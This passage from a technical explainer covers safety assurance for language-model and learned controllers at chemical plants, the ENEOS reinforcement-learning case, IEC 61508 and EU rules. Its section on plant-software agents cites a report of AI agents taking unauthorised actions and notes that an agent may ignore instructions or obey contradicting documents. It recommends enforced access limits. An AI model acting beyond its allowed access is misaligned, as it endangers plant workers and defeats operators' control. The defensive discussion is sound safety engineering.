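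Rosenthal's checker also matched its column more closely than any checker could match a real plant. The column was a simulation, and the checker ran an exact copy of it, except that the copy held the feed constant for the 30 minutes. A checker that simulated the example reactor with a working stirrer would approve more feed even if the real stirrer had broken. The heat-balance rule, which uses measurements of the cooling water, is a simpler and better checker for that case.

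Even with a good checker, the language model may be the wrong controller. It reached new targets with much less error than a conventional predictive controller when the column was far from its normal conditions, but its error was about ten times larger when holding the column steady against disturbances. Rosenthal recommends conventional control by default and a language model only when the plant needs new targets.

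### Safety rules inside the reasoning

In the early 1990s, a British project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) tried to put the safeguard inside the expert system. According to Tech Monitor, it had £1.3 million in funding over three years. The Imperial Cancer Research Fund was to build an application for managing cancer patients, and Lloyd's Register was to build one for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. Queen Mary and Westfield College studied how a program could represent general safety concepts such as "fail-safe".

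Fox and colleagues, who worked on RED, used the term "consequential safety" for the problem that advice can be unsafe even when nobody can find an error in the program or its knowledge base. To address this, they identified general rules for reasoning about safety and designed a decision procedure that could apply them explicitly. RED systems assembled and weighed arguments for and against each decision, so a safety rule could count against an action that the ordinary rules supported.

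At the reactor, such a rule might be: "if any remaining explanation of the readings is dangerous, do not recommend an action that would make it worse." When the stirrer has stopped, R2 and R3 produce an argument for continuing the feed. But overheating also explains a high temperature, and more feed would make it worse, so the rule blocks the recommendation even though the rule doesn't mention the stirrer. It also lets reviewers find the company's safety policy in one place, when it would otherwise be spread over thousands of rules.

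The rule has the same inputs as the rest of the program. If a re-ranged transmitter shows 71 °C for a vessel at 95 °C, the program doesn't consider overheating as an explanation and the rule never applies. A crash also stops the safety rules. General rules can also be wrong in a particular case. The controller whose reactor overheated was following a general instruction to change nothing after a fault, so it kept its cooling valve still. RED's approach could reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but the company can't count it as a second, independent protection in the calculation above.

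### A learned controller at a chemical plant

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with rewards for good results. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between the method's successes in simulation and its use in industry, and *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) attributes this to a lack of certification. One exception is its use on a distillation tower that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan.

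Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a tower at a chemical plant that had to keep its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not managed both, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning controller on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months, entering by hand the ones they accepted, before the controller began to move the valves itself.

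Rule-based limits restrict what the model can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. Operators can switch the model off and return to ordinary operation. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the model works within 5 per cent of the target level. They also recall that, during the first long run, operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the model because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

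That run lasted 35 days in early 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. ENEOS and Yokogawa report steam use about 40 per cent lower than under manual control, and more than four years of operation without problems related to the model. All these figures are the companies' own, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The companies do not report how often the limits or interlocks acted, so outsiders can't tell how much of the good record is due to the model and how much to its safeguards.

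By the formula for continuous operation, 840 hours without a failure supports a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, of no more than one failure in 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four years without a failure would support a claim of no more than one in about 16 months, if the model had stayed the same throughout. That is a good record for controlling a liquid level but far too short for a safety function, and ENEOS did not use the model for one.

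*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) proposes combining a learned controller with an existing one that already reaches its goal reliably, even if inefficiently. ENEOS chose this tower because it had no such controller, so the fallback is to switch off the model and have operators adjust two valves by hand every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, the company has to make sure that enough operators can still do this.

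### Two cooling plants with 83 constraints

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that ran the machines that chill water for a university campus and for a commercial building. Every five minutes it evaluated 100,000 combinations of settings. It discarded any that broke one of 59 limits on actions, or that it predicted would break one of 24 limits on future readings such as temperatures. It then chose among the rest, mainly for low energy use. The building's own control system checked the chosen settings and could change them.

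The engineers could guarantee the limits on actions, because a program can compare a proposed setting with its limit, but not the limits on future readings, because checking those depended on the model's predictions. The limits on actions could also conflict and leave no permitted action, and the engineers had to work out with the building's managers which limits were necessary. A designer therefore needs a fallback for when the limits forbid every action.

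The team alternated days between the learned controller and the conventional rules for three months at each site. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept readings within their limits about as often as the conventional rules did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Occasional violations were acceptable because most of them meant a less comfortable building, but matching the conventional rules' violation rate would not be good enough for a reactor's temperature limit.

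### Edits, retraining and new versions

Each safeguard and test result applies to a particular version of the program. Records can easily leave the version unclear, as they do for ENEOS. Yokogawa (2023) stated that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. It later reported that a new, more stable version began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both statements can be true if the old model would also have worked, but then most of the year's good results came from the new version.

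Regression testing reruns old cases after a change to check that what used to work still does. The amount of testing depends on how far the effects of the change can spread.

| Change | What it may affect | Tests before use | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edited rule | Every chain of rules that uses its conclusion | New decision table; trace of the minimum requirements; all stored cases | The chemist who owns the rule and a second engineer |
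| Retraining | Any output | Stored cases; tests of how outputs respond to each input; new cases the model has not seen | The engineer responsible for the safety case |
| Supplier's update to a language model | Any answer, and its wording, length and speed | Old and new versions side by side; questions without answers; documents with hidden instructions | The same engineer, before the supplier's switch |
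| New sensor, range or raw material | The meaning of the inputs | Known signals from the instrument to the screen; limits and checkers | Process and control engineers together |

Luo and colleagues needed to test how outputs respond to inputs because their model retrained every day. Most of its early data came from fixed rules that rarely varied the settings, so its predictions of energy use often didn't depend on the settings, even though its average error looked good. The engineers therefore wrote unit tests, small checks with a known answer, such as how energy use should change when the chilled water's target temperature moves by 0.5 °F. For the reactor, a similar test would check that more feed never lowers the predicted temperature, all else being equal.

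Daily retraining suits a cooling plant better than a reactor. Each new version for the reactor needs about 30,000 failure-free tests if the company claims no credit for its operators, so nobody can approve one every morning. Comparing the old and new versions on the same cases makes a quarterly update more manageable. If the old version gave the right instruction in all 30,000 cases and the new version gives a different one in 1 per cent, a chemist has only 300 answers to review, which takes five hours at one a minute. The comparison doesn't cover cases outside the set, and the cases lose their value as a test if engineers use them to adjust the new version.

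The company should also be able to undo a change. Staff at Yokkaichi said that if a new model did not work, they could immediately return to the previous one. Restoring an older version is safe only if it still matches the plant. If a technician has changed a transmitter's range since last year, restoring last year's model would also restore the old range.

### Models whose development nobody can inspect

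A company that buys a language model usually can't see its training data or how the supplier tested it. HSE paid Adelard to study a similar problem in operating systems, compilers and other bought-in products with limited design documentation. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises the study.

Wide use can make such a product reliable, because users report faults and the supplier corrects them. Bishop and Bloomfield's earlier theory gives a lower limit on the mean time to failure after a total usage time *t*:

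mean time to failure ≥ (*e* × *t*) ÷ (*N* × *d*)

*N* is the number of faults at first release, *d* is how many times each fault causes a failure before the supplier corrects it, and *e* is 2.718. With 50 faults, each corrected after its first failure, and 100 plants using the product for ten years, *t* is 1,000 years and the limit is 54 years. If an upgrade then adds ten new faults, the 100 plants have only 25 years of combined experience with it after three months, and the limit falls to 6.8 years. A product that keeps adding functions may therefore never become more reliable.

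Nobody can put values for a language model into this formula. Retraining may remove some errors and add others, so *N* has no clear meaning, and millions of conversations about other subjects are little evidence of how reliably the model answers questions about reactors. A buyer can still use the formula as a guide to ask for a version that will not change, a history of reported faults and the time the supplier takes to correct them.

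Bishop and colleagues recommend an "evidence profile" for each bought-in component, which collects test results, analysis, field experience and any outside assessment. Their example is DUST-EXPERT, which relied on Microsoft Windows and a commercial Prolog system. The main defence against a Windows failure was that the user would see the program crash or freeze. A language model can fail without such a sign, so field experience is weaker evidence for it unless somebody checked the answers.

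Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also consider testing alone to be not enough for assurance. When the evidence for a component is weak, Bishop and colleagues suggest limiting the effects of its failures with isolation, external interlocks, checks on its results, and "wrappers", which expose only some of its functions. At the reactor, a wrapper might let the model display only "stop the feed", "check the cooling water" or "call the shift engineer", so it could not display "continue the feed". The model would be less useful, but the plant would no longer depend on it for the most dangerous recommendation.

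They also recommend introducing new products first in applications with low safety requirements. A company might begin by having a model summarise shift logs. The company would learn about slow responses and unannounced updates, but very little about whether the model can recognise an overheating vessel.

### Agents with access to plant software

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes that proposals for using agents to correct plant faults rarely include explicit checks of an action against interlocks and operating limits before the agent takes it. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes fixed fallback rules and fault isolation as critical to using agents in production.

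METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. None of these actions involved a chemical reactor, but after them a company has no reason to treat an instruction such as "never change the trip settings" as a safeguard. The model may not follow the instruction, or may read a document that contradicts it. The company has to restrict the agent's access through equipment and accounts that the agent can't alter.

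For the reactor, this means giving the agent its own read-only account. If the agent has to change something, it sends a request to a separate program that accepts a short list of actions and enforces the limits. The agent's computer should hold no other passwords and have no network route to the trip. Engineers can test this by logging in with the agent's account and trying every forbidden action.

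The limits must apply to the plant as a whole. If ten agents may each raise the feed rate by 2 per cent, together they can raise it by 22 per cent (1.02¹⁰). An agent can also act through people. One with access only to maintenance software could issue a work order to re-range a transmitter or remove a sensor for calibration, and a technician would carry it out. A named engineer should therefore have to approve any work order that affects the trip, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

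### Watching the system in service

If operators are assumed to catch none of the adviser's errors, the company's target allows dangerously wrong advice only about once in 1,000 years, so a decade without an accident is almost no evidence of whether the adviser is getting worse. Engineers need to count more frequent events, such as rejections by the checker, switches to the fallback, demands on the trip, and disagreements between the adviser's temperature reading and the trip's.

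A controller that proposes an action every five minutes makes about 2,000 proposals a week. If the checker normally rejects 2 in 1,000, engineers should see about four rejections a week. Twelve or more would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 weeks, so twelve in the week after a supplier's update is a good reason to restore the old version. One week without rejections is less alarming, but several in a row may mean that the checker's sensor has frozen. Rosenthal's checker also recorded how close each rejected proposal was to each of the nine limits. Recording the same margins for accepted proposals could help engineers detect drift before the checker rejects a proposal.

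Under IEC 61508, organisations should consider procedures for analysing hazardous incidents, including those that only had the potential to create a hazard, and for making a repeat less likely. *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, by Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, describes a project for HSE to help companies do this. HSE's earlier guidance, *Out of Control*, had drawn on only 34 incidents. The project's trials were to use typical events instead of major accidents, because companies notice and investigate those anyway.

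The record of a wrong answer from a language model should include the exact model version, the operator's question, the documents the search returned, the plant readings, the full answer, the checker's decision and what the operator did. Without the version and the documents, engineers may not be able to reproduce the answer. Bishop and colleagues want such reports to circulate throughout a company and, where possible, between users of the same product. Sharing reports matters more for a language model, because one update can introduce the same error on the same day at every plant that uses the model.

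People also have to be willing to report errors. Bowell and colleagues list organisational and individual resistance to reporting among the wider problems they expected. An operator who followed wrong advice may expect to be blamed, and one who caught the error may see nothing worth reporting. The second operator's report is more useful because it reaches the engineers before anyone is hurt.

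## What standards and regulators require

The company also needs to know which rules apply to its reactor adviser and how binding each one is. A law binds everyone it covers. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, and guidance only advises. Even when standards are voluntary, a British company has good reason to follow them. According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a professional body for engineers, companies normally show that well-established technology is safe by conforming to standards and other recognised codes. Where none exists, they can argue from first principles, but with less assurance that an inspector will agree.

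### How IEC 61508 treats artificial intelligence

The second edition of IEC 61508 Part 3 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2010) covers software. Tables in an annex grade techniques by safety integrity level (SIL), and one row is labelled "Artificial intelligence / fault correction". According to *AI at work* (2021), the standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives the entry for SIL 2 to SIL 4 as "NR", not recommended.

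NR is strong advice but not a ban. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry group's guide for assessors, explains that NR means "positively not recommended" where the standard applies it to the independence of reviewers, and that a company that goes ahead anyway should give its reasons. The standard uses NR the same way for techniques.

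The row is also limited to fault correction. Suppose the temperature sensor for the reactor's trip drifts, and a program estimates the true temperature from the cooling water and substitutes its estimate. That is fault correction, and the standard advises against it if the trip has to meet SIL 2. A learned model that uses working sensors to decide when to close the feed valve isn't correcting a fault in the control system. Braband and Schäbe, who work for the railway supplier Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that artificial intelligence in this role is a feature of the control system, so the row does not apply.

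Their reading fits the text better than a general ban does. Part 7 of the standard explains the row by describing systems whose rules engineers can derive from the specification and check against it, which fits an expert system but not a neural network. Part 7 also calls artificial intelligence very efficient for forecasting faults and supporting maintenance, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on the whole technology.

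Others read the table more strictly. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) links the entry to dynamic reconfiguration, a separate row with the same NR grades, and concludes that learned components cannot directly meet the standard. The link makes sense for a model that keeps retraining on live plant data, but it is weaker if engineers freeze the model's weights before installing it, because the model then no longer reconfigures itself. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) reports that standards for railways, process plant and machinery treat artificial intelligence just as rigidly, and that IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear software, bans it at high integrity levels. The paper also found that the car industry's ISO 26262 did not mention it.

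### What an assessor will ask for

A learned model that is exempt from one row of a table must still meet the other requirements of Part 3. The 61508 Association (2023) publishes a template that divides the software requirements into 45 numbered targets, several of which are hard for such a model to meet.

Software requirements must be precise, unambiguous and testable. "Stop the feed above 95 °C" meets this standard, but "Recognise an overheating vessel" is too vague, and a company usually trains a model because it can't write a more exact requirement. The validation plan must set out the input signals, expected outputs and pass criteria. The hazard analysis must feed into the software requirements, and the assessor looks for an analysis of common causes of failure.

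Configuration management, the control of versions, requires the company to be able to rebuild any earlier version and to keep master copies for as long as the software is in service. For a rule base, this means keeping some files. For a learned model, it also means keeping the training data, the training program and its settings. A company that rents a language model over a network cannot rebuild earlier versions or keep master copies. If the supplier updates the model every quarter, a plant that runs for 20 years will go through 80 versions.

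The guide for assessors also describes three levels of rigour, taken from an advisory annex of the standard:

| Rigour | Meaning | Aim for it at | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No objective pass criteria, or only limited ones | SIL 1 and 2 | A chemist tries some cases and judges the answers |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence | SIL 3, where available | 15,000 tests with no failure allowed |
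| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the property holds | SIL 4, where available | The proof that the small network says "stop" between 90 and 95 °C |

The examples, which are not from the guide, suggest that the missing specification is a bigger obstacle than lack of rigour to using a small learned model in a SIL 2 function. Engineers can test such a model to R2 and sometimes prove properties of it. But a proof that the network outputs "stop" in a certain range is useful only if the engineers chose the range well.

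The assessor's independence also depends on the SIL. An independent person is enough at SIL 1. The standard recommends an independent person or department at SIL 2, an independent department or organisation at SIL 3, and only an independent organisation at SIL 4. The stricter choice would be sensible for a learned model at SIL 2 and SIL 3, because few developers have experience of getting such a model approved.

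### The third edition and TS 22440

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 3, went out for a vote in February 2025, and IEC registered the final text for approval on 1 June 2026. Sources give different release dates. One catalogue gave 14 September 2026 while marking the document unpublished, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected date. The newest entries, from IEC (2026) for Part 1 and IEC (2026) for Part 3, list both parts as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. Until IEC publishes them, assessors will keep using the 2010 edition.

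The new edition sorts software by the technology classes of TR 5469, which depend on how well engineers can assure the technology. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British standards body's copy of the 2025 draft scope of Part 1, applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software only with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions Class III software only in a note, which allows companies to apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a language model, even though the certificate would cover only the computer and not the model's answers.

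The draft scope of Part 3, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, is less clear. It says the standard applies to Class I, then lists Classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb, so a reader can't tell whether the standard covers them. IEC's 2026 summary of Part 1 mentions a "clarification" on artificial intelligence and says the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance. It gives clause numbers for human factors and security but none for artificial intelligence. So the detailed requirements for learned models will probably have to come from TS 22440.

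That document, TS 22440, isn't ready either. TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information, whereas a technical specification can set requirements that a company may claim to meet. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1 of TS 22440, lists it as a project. It will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to design or verify safety functions. Part 3, the worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. BSI says specialists in AI and functional safety are writing the series in a joint group. If IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer companies with a Class II model to a document they can't yet buy.

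Other changes will affect knowledge-based systems of every kind. IEC lists new requirements on regression testing in Part 3 and moves the analysis of software failures from the final assessment to the software architecture design stage, when design changes cost less. A new annex covers support tools, which matters to a company that uses a language model to write or check trip logic. A separate annex gives guidance on data-driven systems.

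### European law on machinery and artificial intelligence

Following IEC 61508 doesn't prove that a company complies with European law. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's blog post, notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive. A manufacturer who follows it therefore doesn't get the legal presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

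From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 binds manufacturers who sell in the EU. Manufacturers can't certify safety components alone if the components have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure safety functions. An outside body must assess them. The same rule applies to machines with such systems built in, but only for those systems. The lawmakers had in mind products like the camera that stops a refuse lorry's bin lift. A manufacturer might argue that a camera whose model is frozen before sale no longer evolves. The wording leaves room for that argument, but it would be risky to design a product that depends on it.

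The regulation also requires the manufacturer's hazard analysis to cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way after sale. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and a log must show which versions of the safety software were installed after sale. These requirements are close to the limits and records that the company planned for its reactor controller.

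The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes a safety component as "high-risk" in two cases. The first is when it is part of a product covered by listed EU laws and those laws require an outside assessment. The second is when it is used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management throughout their life, controls on training data, automatic logs, human oversight and a stated level of accuracy.

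These duties were due to start in 2026 and 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The 2024 Act put machinery in the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For a second group, which includes cars and aircraft, requirements on artificial intelligence come through the product law instead. Lawmakers debated moving machinery into the second group while they negotiated the Omnibus, so a manufacturer should check the consolidated annex before planning for 2028. In either case, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements start about 18 months before the August 2028 date.

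The example reactor's adviser could well fall outside both laws. Chemical manufacturing isn't among the listed infrastructure, and an adviser that a company builds for its own control room may not be a component of any machine on the market. A similar adviser at a power station might be a safety component in the supply of electricity. The original Act counted a component as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property, and the hazard study showed how the adviser's failure could endanger them.

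### Nuclear, cyber security and workplace regulators

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper, which sets no new requirements, suggests sorting applications by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the system operates. A program that summarises maintenance notes is low on both scales, and one that moves control rods is high on both. The regulators want developers to keep using established safety engineering and also to consider training data, human factors and changes over the system's life.

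The two scales resemble the questions the company asked when judging whether its adviser was safety-related, although an adviser whose operators confirm everything it displays would score too low on autonomy. British nuclear site licences also have legally binding conditions that already require control of changes to the plant. A site that connects a language model to its control room therefore needs a safety justification even if no guidance mentions language models. For rule-based systems, the American guidelines in NUREG/CR-6316 remain far more specific about how to check the knowledge.

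In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical plant. The guidance isn't binding, but it is blunter than the nuclear paper on one point, advising that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plant. It also favours sending data out of the control network to the model over giving the model access to that network, and it leaves responsibility for safety with the plant's operators. For the reactor, the guidance supports the one-way link and the read-only account.

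HSE says existing law already applies. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, whatever the technology. HSE expects a risk assessment wherever a use of artificial intelligence affects health and safety, with suitable controls, including for cyber security. The legal duty is binding now, with no transition period, and it covers the reactor adviser, the refuse lorry and the firm whose risk assessments GPT-4 wrote. It is the least specific of these rules, so an inspector won't ask for 15,000 tests. After an accident, though, a court may ask why the company thought its evidence was enough.

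### The rules compared

| Rule and its force | Hazard analysis | Reliability evidence | Human oversight | Change control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition: voluntary, in use now | Required; its results become software requirements | A failure target for each SIL, plus graded techniques | A person can be part of the safety system; little detail | Authorised changes; earlier versions can be rebuilt |
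| Machinery Regulation: binding from 20 January 2027 | Must cover the machine's intended evolution | Assessment by an outside body; no numerical target | People can correct the machine at all times | Log of safety software versions |
| AI Act, high-risk duties: binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Stated accuracy; no maximum failure rate | People can override it and know the danger of over-reliance | New assessment after a substantial change, unless planned and assessed at the start |
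| Nuclear regulators' paper, 2024: advice | By consequence of failure and degree of autonomy | Established safety engineering | Human factors considered from the design onwards | Managed over the whole life |
| Cyber agencies' principles, 2025: advice | Includes attacks and new routes into the plant | Testing before use | People stay responsible for safety decisions | Continued monitoring and testing |
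| Health and Safety at Work Act and HSE's position: binding now | Risk assessment for uses that affect safety | Whatever shows that risk is as low as reasonably practicable | One possible control | Reassess when the risk changes |

Only IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for reliability. A company could satisfy the AI Act by stating that its model is right 95 per cent of the time, provided that this is true and appropriate to the use. The model's failure probability would then be 0.05, which is 250 times the reactor's 0.0002. The human oversight requirements are also weak, because most ask that a person be able to intervene, which is much easier to show than that the person will notice when to do so.

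### Should a learned model carry out a safety function?

People who want learned models kept out of safety functions usually point to the properties that Part 3 tries to secure. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* lists those that artificial intelligence may compromise, including correctness against a specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour, and a verifiable and testable design. The practical argument is that safety functions work because they are simple enough for somebody to understand completely. The trip at 95 °C has one sensor, one threshold and one valve, and it protects the vessel against scale, a broken stirrer and causes that nobody has thought of. A learned model in its place might stop fewer good batches, but the engineers would lose the one part of the plant they fully understand.

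This is persuasive for the reactor because the dangerous condition is easy to measure, but it is much less persuasive for the bin lift. The traditional protection is a light barrier, which stops a machine when something breaks a beam. *AI at work* notes that a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy artificial intelligence pointed to such classic devices for safety-critical functions. But bins also have to cross the danger zone, and a barrier that stopped the lift for every bin would be useless, so the crew would soon disable it. The protection therefore has to tell a person from a bin, which takes something like a learned model.

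A camera that misses one person in 50 falls far short of SIL 2. It would still prevent 98 per cent of the accidents on a lorry that had no protection, as long as crews behaved as before. Refusing it for failing the standard would leave workers unprotected, which is the best argument for a route to approval. Opponents fairly reply that if crews trusted the camera and stepped into the danger zone 50 times as often, the benefit would disappear (50 × 0.02 = 1). Testing the camera alone can't show whether crews would do this.

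Those who want a route disagree about its form. Braband and Schäbe would keep the SIL and treat the model's errors like random hardware failures, giving them part of the permitted failure probability. Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The same method works for a learned trip on a reactor that uses the difference between the heat the reaction should release and the heat the cooling water removes.

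Suppose the missing heat averages 0 kW in healthy batches and 66 kW in badly cooled ones, and varies around both averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 kW. The trip stops the feed above 30 kW. The chance that it misses a badly cooled vessel is:

Φ((30 − 66) ÷ 10) = Φ(−3.6) = 0.00016

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given number of standard deviations. Suppose the trip may fail on at most 1 demand in 200, a probability of 0.005, and the sensors and valve account for 0.004 of that. The limit for the model is then 0.001, which it easily meets.

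But the engineers had to learn the 66 kW from data. If they had only ten badly cooled batches to learn from, the true average could plausibly be 60 kW. The chance of a miss would then be Φ(−3.0) = 0.00135, which is above the allowed limit. Lowering the threshold to 25 kW reduces it to 0.00023 but stops one healthy batch in 160 instead of one in 740. An assessor can follow every step of this calculation, and it is more honest than assuming that a learned function never errs.

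However, the calculation depends on the bell curves. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they assumed that they knew the true model. They illustrate the risk of this assumption with four data sets by the statistician Francis Anscombe, which have nearly identical summary statistics but such different shapes that a straight line describes only one of them properly. Nobody can look at the shape in a network with thousands of weights. They also considered relying on service experience, but SIL 1 would take three million hours without a failure. The ENEOS distillation controller's four years come to about 35,000 hours, roughly 1 per cent of that.

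They are too lenient in expecting that an assistance system will normally need no safety integrity level (SIL) if a person can always override it. The pilots who accepted the route between two thunderstorms could have overridden their system.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that rules for selecting measures by SIL can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes replacing the fixed tables with a written argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. IET also thinks that alternative safety arguments will have to fill the gap between learned models and conventional good practice, but advises caution where the consequences could be severe. A written argument can cover factors that fixed tables leave out, such as how crews behave around a camera. However, it sets no common threshold, so two assessors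 could disagree about the same camera. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete published safety argument for any application of artificial intelligence, so assessors had no example to follow.

The case for keeping learned models out is stronger for the reactor than for the bin lift, because a simple trip already does the job and a better model can work beside it. For the bin lift, a route to approval seems worth having. It could start at SIL 1, where the 2010 table lists no objection and 299 failure-free tests on realistic scenes would be feasible. The manufacturer would also have to monitor whether crews became careless.

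A language model bought from a supplier would fail under either approach today. Braband and Schäbe require the developer to disclose the model to the assessor, and warn that the analysis gets harder as the model becomes more flexible. The assessor could not analyse a model if its supplier won't reveal how it was trained and replaces it every quarter.
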